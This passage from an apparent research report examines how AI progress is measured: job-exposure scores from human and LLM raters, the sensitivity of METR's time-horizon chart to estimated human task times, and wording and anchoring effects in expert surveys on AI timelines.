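| **Humans: E1** | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| **Humans: not E1** | 91 | 759 | 850 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 808 tasks, but 759 of those were tasks that neither had labeled as directly exposed (E1). Of the 150 tasks that humans labeled E1, GPT-4 gave the same label to about a third. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86, or 75%, so kappa is about 0.23, almost the same as in the invented example in the first section. A rater who never used the E1 label would have matched the humans on 850 tasks, 42 more than GPT-4 did.

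When E2 counts in full, humans mark 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 marks 56%. Chance agreement is then only about 50%, and kappa is 0.64. The humans and GPT-4 agreed fairly well about which tasks language models might help with once the right software was written, but poorly about which tasks a model could already speed up alone. That poor agreement is a problem for tracking capability, because direct exposure is the part of the rubric that describes existing systems.

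Even the better figure may somewhat overstate agreement, since the team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. The comparison also pairs GPT-4 only with humans and with itself under a second rubric, so it doesn't show how much two people would have disagreed with each other.

Eloundou and colleagues report that agreement improves when the ratings are averaged by occupation. An occupation has about 19 tasks, so some of the errors cancel. Even after averaging, the results depend heavily on how much weight E2 gets. By the human labels, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and 49% have at least half exposed if E2 counts in full. The weighting of tasks within a job causes smaller oddities. Barbers, for example, get a fairly high score, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how important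 each task is to the job.

Eloundou and colleagues state most of these limits, but according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), other researchers tend to omit them when they reuse the scores. The scores describe what was technically feasible with a language model in early 2023, and economists still use them in employment research in 2026.

### AI models as raters

GPT-4 can rate thousands of tasks cheaply, but the ratings may depend on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to rate the same tasks with the Eloundou rubric. Each pair of models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks, and the models' mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

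Different models can give the same job very different scores. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed in the original GPT-4 scores, just over 50% in GPT-5's, and 80% in Claude's. Some of this variation comes from different interpretations of the question, as it did among the OECD's human experts. Claude gave high scores to jobs that consist largely of supervising people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low scores.

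The numbers are also easy to misreport. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, but Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives the same range as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure".

Two other studies found much better agreement, but neither used the same question. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) assesses how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practices and receives rewards for success. Its rubric gives zero to any task that needs a human body. Models rate the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily a computer could check the result, and the average becomes a score out of 100. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies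 and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Eloundou classes but lowers the threshold to a 25% time saving. Nine models each gave the probability of each class for 44 general work activities in 25 groups of British occupations.

| | Yin and colleagues | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Henseke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for each task | One label | Eight scores from 1 to 10, or zero | A probability for each label |
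| AI models | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agreement between models | 57–73% identical labels | Correlation of 0.87–0.90 | Rank correlation of 0.74–0.92 |
| Mean exposure | 0.14–0.51 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.29–0.46 |

The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Under a single-label rubric, a model that gives E0 and E1 nearly equal probability has to pick one, so a slight shift in those probabilities can change the score from 0 to 1. If the model reports the probabilities instead, the same shift changes the score by a few hundredths. Henseke and colleagues tested this by giving the original single-label rubric to a model that had already rated the tasks under the new one. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models.

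Agreement between models also depends on what they are rating. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts for several qualities, and the average correlation between models was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. Exposure to AI seems closer to integrity than to sentiment, because readers can reasonably disagree about what "exposure" covers.

Researchers can easily overestimate an AI rater's reliability if they only rerun one model on the same prompt. When Henseke and colleagues reran each model this way, reliability was 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another. It fell to about 0.85 when the wording changed slightly, and to about 0.75 between versions of Google's models, which was no better than between models from different companies. Researchers who get stable answers by rerunning one model have therefore learned very little about whether next year's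 version would agree.

Averaging ratings from several models improves reliability, just as it does with people. In the nine-model study, a single model's reliability was 0.75 and the average of all nine reached 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. But averaging can't remove errors that the models share, and they were trained on overlapping text, which probably includes years of articles about which jobs AI will change. Henseke and colleagues state that their method can't detect such errors.

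### When a ranking is enough

The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, so Henseke and colleagues discard the levels and use only each job's rank. The ranks are stable at the extremes, though less so at the top. All nine models put physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities, and all nine kept the three lowest occupations in the bottom eight of 78. Near the top, media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th.

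Yin reports the opposite for the models in the Northwestern study, whose rankings "barely correlate with each other". The rubrics differ enough that both findings could be right, so nobody can assume that a particular rubric gives stable rankings without checking.

High correlations across all jobs can also be misleading, because they largely reflect the easy distinction between physical work and desk work. In the reinforcement-learning index, about 44% of tasks score zero because they are physical. Suppose two models both give those tasks zero, and each model's scores for the remaining tasks average 52 points with a standard deviation of 15, but the two sets of remaining scores are uncorrelated. The models' scores across all tasks would still correlate at 0.84.

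Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found something similar when they compared their index with the Eloundou scores. The correlation with GPT-4's ratings was 0.91 across occupations, but only 0.38 once they left out the physical tasks. With the human ratings, it fell from 0.85 to −0.10. The two indices were meant to measure different things, so they need not agree. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.91 would not know how differently they rank office work. Researchers who report that rankings are stable should therefore also report the correlation among non-physical tasks.

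Indexes that measure different things can disagree even when compared across all jobs. The overall scores in the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) correlate with GPT-4's ratings at 0.54 by task and 0.41 by occupation. The occupation correlation rises to 0.78 when the comparison includes only the share of each job suited to language-model AI.

Some uses of these ratings need only a rough ranking of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to study more closely for its employment projections. If a model scores every job too high, the same occupations still rank highest. Sorting occupations into exposure groups also requires only ranks if the top group is defined as, for example, the most exposed quarter, but it requires accurate scores if the boundary is a fixed score.

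Comparing pay or hiring in more and less exposed jobs also requires only ranks, though the result can still depend on the rater. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen relative to pay in other jobs, by about 2% across the middle half of the exposure range, whichever model did the rating. (The fall began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause.) Their results for job advertisements varied by model. After they adjusted for how easily people can do the work from home, ratings from seven models implied that exposed occupations had gained since 2022, while ratings from two implied a small loss. Yin and colleagues found that exposure was associated with a statistically significant fall in county employment using one model's ratings and an insignificant rise using another's.

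Estimating how many jobs are exposed to AI, or whether AI can do more than last year, requires absolute ratings, not just a ranking of tasks. Those ratings depend heavily on the cut-off. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, although the order of tasks barely changed (rank agreement of 0.90). A count of "highly exposed" jobs is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold.

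Ranks cannot show progress in AI, since the average job is at the 50th percentile in any year. Henseke and colleagues report that exposure in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, but almost all of that came from people moving into different occupations. The task ratings were the same in both years, so the rise doesn't measure progress in AI. The stability of rankings therefore doesn't help capability forecasters much, because they can't use ranks to track progress.

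### Retrieved evidence and updated rubrics

Having a newer model redo the ratings does not give a clean trend, because the rater changes along with the technology. According to the Financial Times, GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs as roughly twice as exposed on average as GPT-4 had. Part of that increase may be real progress, since newer models were trained on text about abilities that AI did not have when GPT-4 was trained. But if the rubric still describes the systems of 2023, the correct answers have not changed, so at least one set of ratings is wrong. If the rubric covers current tools, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from better AI and how much from a rater that scores more leniently. Yin and coauthors warn, in the Northwestern article, that running an old rubric with a new model would bias the new scores relative to the old ones.

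Mouchel and colleagues built an index that researchers can re-estimate. In their updated rubric, E1 refers to an AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Seven models rated 18,796 tasks. For each task, they received up to five passages from a collection of news articles and research abstracts, plus information about working conditions in the occupation. The models were instructed to divide each task into parts and base the label on the part that takes up most of the time. A task that consists mainly of examining a patient therefore stays at E0 even if AI can write the notes afterwards.

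This additional material lowered the mean score from 0.465 to 0.311. The mean of GPT-4's ratings from 2023 was 0.348. The study added the passages, the job information and the instructions together, so it can't show which of them lowered the scores. The instruction about the main part of the task seems a likely cause.

The evidence did not clearly improve the ranking of tasks. Mouchel and colleagues checked how often a task that people use Claude for was rated higher than one they don't, counting only tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 54% for GPT-4's ratings, 65% for the seven models without evidence, and 64% for the same models with evidence. Nearly all of the gain over GPT-4's ratings came from using several newer models and a new rubric. For whole occupations, the evidence helped a little, raising the correlation with Claude usage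 from 0.60 to 0.66.

Mouchel and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores to match Claude usage more closely. The procedure gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings, because usage is zero for 92% of tasks and low ratings fit zeros best. General pediatricians fell from 0.48 in the old scores to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Usage data are observations rather than opinions, but they reflect a platform's customers as well as AI. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found that switching from one platform's data to another's changed an estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey and found that, in most of the occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. If people doing nearly identical work differ this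 much in whether they use AI, low usage is weak evidence that AI can't do a task.

Neither new evidence nor usage data can settle how much credit E2 tasks should get. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and recalculated how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New index | New index, adjusted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
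| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit, both new indices count more exposed workers than the old ratings do, and with full credit they count far fewer. An economist could therefore use the same two sets of labels to report that exposure had risen by more than half since 2023 or fallen by more than a third. This choice also affects how occupations rank. The rank correlation between the old ratings and the adjusted index is 0.92 with half or full credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

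The new index has a clear advantage for measuring change because all seven models have openly available weights. Researchers can keep these models and rerun them in later years with the same rubric and newer evidence, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model. Any change in the scores would then come from the evidence, apart from some random variation between runs. That would be a large improvement on replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5. The scores would still depend on what journalists and academics write about, and Mouchel and colleagues caution that news reports can be promotional and cover some occupations much better than others. A year of excited articles about AI in law could raise the scores of paralegals without any change in what AI can do for them.

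## Expert estimates of how long a task takes a person

Working time is measured in minutes or hours, so researchers can check an estimate of it with a clock. Exposure scores have no natural unit, which is why economists often use ranks instead. Task durations also underlie METR's chart of time horizons, one of the most widely cited trend lines in AI, so researchers can work out how an error in the durations affects a forecast.

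### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

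METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has an h of two hours and a β of 1. It succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, because 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. It succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

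Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before an update in November 2026.

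### Measured and estimated times

In the original study, METR timed people on 148 of 169 tasks and had researchers estimate the other 21, or 12%. In January 2026 it enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that estimates now supply 29% of the task lengths. METR timed people on all 66 tasks that take only seconds, so estimates supply about 41% of the lengths for the remaining tasks. METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models, have no timed attempts.

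In March 2026 METR checked its estimates on tasks that people had also completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for single timed attempts. A task estimated at two hours could therefore take anywhere from 30 minutes to eight hours, and about one estimate in five misses by more than that. By METR's figures for the random error, an estimate gives about half as much information as one timed attempt. Four successful attempts would narrow the factor to about 1.6.

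This check could cover only tasks that somebody had finished. METR uses estimates mainly for tasks that nobody attempted or nobody completed, and those may well be harder to judge.

Even when people are timed, how long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon is best read as the working time of a skilled newcomer. METR also discards failed attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

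### Estimates in finance and software

The same difference between insiders and newcomers affects other benchmarks. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks that each require a complete financial model in a spreadsheet. A finance professional who helped design the tasks estimated that they would take 12.5 hours on average. Analysts with two to five years' experience did ten of them and took 18.3 hours on average, so the estimates were about 31% too low.

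| Type of financial model | Estimated hours | Observed hours, two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | 12–16 | 20 and 17 |
| Three linked financial statements | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Leveraged buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Lender's credit analysis | 10–12 | 7.5 and 6.5 |
| Discounted cash flow | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |

The average hides errors in both directions. Across task types, the midpoints of the estimates vary by a factor of only 1.6, while the observed times vary by a factor of five. Krumdick and colleagues attribute the slow times partly to the grading rules that the analysts had to follow, and the fast credit analyses to practice on the similar buyout models. They also list a benchmark, APEX-Agents, on which experts guessed too high on average, estimating 1.8 hours for tasks that took 1.4.

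In software, the largest errors were on easy tasks. Annotators sorted the 500 repairs to real programs in SWE-bench Verified into four time ranges. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" range, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 32.9 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes that METR had assigned to that range. Two repairs from the one-to-four-hour range averaged 131.6 minutes, close to the assigned 120. The annotators had pictured an engineer who already knew the code, and that knowledge probably saves proportionally more time on a small repair.

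AI models don't estimate durations reliably either. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long tasks would take an expert. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer repairs properly. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, they ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

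### What these errors do to a trend

A simple formula can describe both kinds of error:

estimated time = c × (true time)^b

The factor c is a constant exaggeration or understatement. The exponent b describes how the error changes with task length. If b is 0.9, a task that is ten times as long as another appears only 7.9 times as long.

Suppose an AI's true horizon doubles every D months. Each doubling multiplies the charted horizon by 2^b, so the charted doubling time is D ÷ b. The factor c moves the whole line up or down but does not change the doubling time. A forecaster can therefore correct the charted doubling time by multiplying it by b. A charted doubling time of four months becomes 3.6 months if b is 0.9, and 4.4 months if b is 1.1.

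Errors in b matter far more for distant dates. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. If the estimate for every task were off by the finance benchmark's average error, a forecast would move by only about two months at the recent pace.

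The SWE-bench errors are the more damaging kind. Between the two ranges METR checked, the assigned times rise 31-fold while the measured times rise fourfold, which gives a b of about 2.5. METR's chart for that benchmark shows a doubling time of around 70 days, which becomes roughly 170 days when multiplied by 2.5. METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. Six repairs are far too few to estimate b precisely, but they support Kwa and colleagues' explanation that underestimates of easy tasks made progress look too fast. The finance estimates err the other way, with a b well below 1, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply.

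METR's main chart has some protection against drift in the estimates because its tasks cover a wide range of lengths. If estimates drifted by a factor of two between the ends of a 10,000-fold range, b would be only about 1.08. In a separate analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and push b below 1.

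A trend over the last year or two is much more vulnerable to errors in the estimates, because it covers a narrower range of task lengths. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks. Then b is 1.25 over that range, and a true doubling time of five months appears as four. Forecasters would see an acceleration that came entirely from the estimates. METR concedes that it could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration for this reason. Anyone who extrapolates the recent pace instead of the long-run one relies much more on the estimated task times.

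### How much the modelling choices matter

In its March 2026 analysis, METR also recalculated horizons under different assumptions. It focused mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the set contains | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
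| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for random error in task times | About 30% lower for the best models, but possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, but possibly 0–50% |
| Capping task times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |

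Because of the curve's shape, better results on easy tasks can lower an AI system's 50% horizon. AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

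Random errors in task times also bias horizon estimates, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR has overestimated. A model that solves them therefore looks more capable than it is. One correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed the 50% horizons of models older than Opus 4.5. If this correction is right, the recent part of the trend is too steep. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain, and its published confidence intervals don't include this source of error.

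Most of these alternatives fall within the published intervals, which are very wide. They matter most for forecasts of whether a particular model will pass a given number of hours, because a change of method could change the answer. Forecasters extrapolating over several years should start from the fitted line instead of the latest model's horizon, and should test how far the date moves when the newest horizons are cut by a third.

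### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same thing

Even if the task times were perfect, equal steps on METR's chart might not represent equal progress. Liu and colleagues inferred each task's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, then fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. They found that horizons doubled about every six months. They regard this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's task times to fit the line. If b is not 1 for those times, their trend has the same fault.

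In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is a straight line. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they fitted a curve that was free to bend. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were little harder for AI systems than two-minute ones, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times may be part of the reason. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

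The bent curve predicted held-out results better than the straight one on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the re-analysis barely changes current horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's general ability from all its results, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of working time, and a forecaster can extrapolate its trend with more confidence than its values in hours.

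Estimates of how long tasks take people matter in forecasts of when AI will handle month-long projects, but the evidence for tasks that long is thin. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight-line trend in difficulty continues for such tasks. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement in AI could extend the time horizon from days to weeks, but if it rises more steeply, the horizon could stall even while AI keeps improving at the same rate.

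## Anchoring and question wording

Nobody can yet check a forecast that machines will do every task by 2047, but researchers can check whether such forecasts are consistent by asking a question in two ways that should produce the same answer. If the two answers are 20 years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 years or more.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI includes this test in every question about when AI will reach a milestone. A random half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get the fixed-years wording and estimate how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent sees the same wording throughout. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50. An earlier survey used 40 by mistake,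 and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

The HLMI dates in the first section, 17 years away under one wording and 34 under the other, come from curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers. The gap also appears in the raw medians from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it isn't only a product of the fitting.

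| Chance given in the question | Median answer | Period given in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

These medians are directly comparable. If the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years, then half of the group asked for years think HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years. Since AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, the group asked for probabilities should give a median of about 50% for 20 years. Their median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years.

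The two groups also differed sharply on when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. The median respondent given the fixed-years wording put the chance at 50% by 2043. Of the respondents given the other wording, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

Earlier surveys found the same effect. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report it for every prediction question in their 2016 survey and in their pilot studies, although they regard the two wordings as logically equivalent. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 survey of 296 researchers in which the fixed-probabilities wording made timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, a milestone 20 years away under the fixed-probabilities wording would be about 47 years away under the other.

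Several things could cause the gap. Respondents who see periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the plausible range and spread their probabilities across it. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording are asked when the chance will reach 90%, which implies that it will. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", but others with similar doubts may have named a year anyway. Survey designers could test the first explanation by varying the periods at random. If the median probability for 20 years changed when the list ended at 80 years instead of 40, the list would be part of the cause.

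Nobody knows which wording is more accurate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the psychological research on forecasting, so they averaged the two, and later rounds of ESPAI have done the same. ESPAI's shorter-term milestones use both wordings, so their outcomes will provide some evidence. But the same advances in AI affect most of these milestones, so if progress is faster than most respondents expected, the wording that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly all of them. That would be little evidence of how it would perform in a slower period.

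The choice of wording also matters when forecasters compare surveys. According to Grace and colleagues, other recent surveys of HLMI dates used fixed probabilities. Anyone who compares those surveys with ESPAI's average of both wordings will see the expected date move later even if no expert has changed their mind. In 2023 the gap between the wordings was 17 years, more than the 13 years the combined HLMI forecast had moved since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

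### All tasks or all occupations

ESPAI also asks some respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two questions describe nearly the same state of the world, but the answers are decades apart. In 2023, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years. Under the fixed-years wording, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

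The combined forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three rounds. Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the tasks that make up any occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That difference could explain a small gap, but not one this large. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if science is not disrupted. Allowing for disruption would lower this to 2% only if they thought there was about a 93% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI.

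The word "occupation" may also have brought to mind physical work, which robots do badly, while "task" suggests work on a computer. But when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the FAOL group most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientific ones (77), which is some evidence against this explanation. Some respondents may instead have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, which could easily come decades after it became possible. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but the survey doesn't show how many people followed it.

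The phrase "all occupations" may also make people think of the single hardest job. "Every task" is just as strict, but it may not prompt people to look for the hardest case. The 2016 results suggest that the word "all" isn't the whole explanation. HLMI would have to include AI research, since AI research consists of tasks. Yet respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, 109 years away. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

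Question order seems a more likely cause. Before they reach the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They therefore answer with a particularly difficult job in mind, and perhaps a late date for it. The HLMI group isn't asked these questions first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking them of a random half of the HLMI group. If that half's dates moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, the difference in definitions would explain little of the gap.

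Changing the definition of HLMI may affect forecasts less than these incidental features of the question. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents an easier definition, in which machines outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. A group of 49 people from the 2016 survey got the original, stricter definition and gave a 50% chance by 2076. The two dates were 41 and 57 years away, a ratio of 1.4, while whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities changed timelines by a factor of about 2.3. The comparison is rough because the groups consisted of different people and one was small.

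The definitions don't seem to justify a 50-year gap between the medians, so most of it is probably a real inconsistency. People who have never worked out a date for either milestone build one from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski says purists might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. The FAOL answers give this some support. For 2080 and 2100 they form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, as they might if respondents had pictured different things. The HLMI answers are less polarized.

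People who rely on second-hand reports of ESPAI rarely learn about the gap between its HLMI and FAOL dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported either date, six giving only HLMI and one giving both. He prefers to merge the two questions into one curve, partly because readers will otherwise choose the result that suits them. Merging makes selective quotation harder, but it also hides the best evidence that the dates are sensitive to question wording.

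### Numbers supplied with the question

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their estimates toward it. Survey designers often supply a number on purpose, because people can't forecast a change without knowing the current value. This baseline is supposed to influence the answers, but it distorts them when it is wrong or when people rely on it too heavily.

In LEAP's question about work hours, described in the first section, everyone saw the same 2% baseline, so the baseline's effect is unknown. A 2025 survey by the AI Digest allows a better estimate, because some of its baselines were wrong by known amounts. Its 421 respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

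The largest error was in the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. The research organization Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

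If every forecaster multiplied the stated baseline of $4.7 billion by some growth factor, the median forecast implies a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. Epoch AI's correction is smaller. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would have removed only 22% of the error. The true effect may be smaller still, since some forecasters probably looked up newer figures. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating revenue growth, which was about 4.8-fold during the year.

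Some people may also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower. The baseline gave some protection against this because it was itself annualized, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth factor got an annualized forecast even if they had misunderstood the term.

Other baselines changed while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who responded before o3, and about 10% above it among those who responded afterwards. The overall median of 40% was very close to the final 40.7%, but that accuracy is partly due to the mix of early and late respondents.

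Most of this shift was probably not anchoring, because o3 was important news and a sensible forecaster would have responded to it even if the survey had given no baseline. But the new baseline of 24% came from OpenAI's internal testing, whereas the final result depended on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Later respondents therefore started about five points too high, which could explain some or all of their overshoot.

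The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs from the previous section, was 88%, but the final score was 80.9%. The outdated baseline can't explain this error. o3 raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, but the AI Digest updated its figures only several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from the 55% figure. That should have made their forecasts too low, so with the correct baseline the median would probably have been even further above the final score.

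People don't always use the numbers they are given. The survey included the maximum possible score on each task in RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. Those scores imply an overall maximum of about 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that. Epoch AI suspects that they never considered the limit.

Examples can act as anchors too, and the effect may be largest for very small probabilities. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Grace and colleagues report that different ways of asking produced answers almost a factor of a million apart. Estimates were much lower when respondents saw example odds of other improbable events. Someone who writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" may not realize that 1% is high for a catastrophe until they compare it with other rare events.

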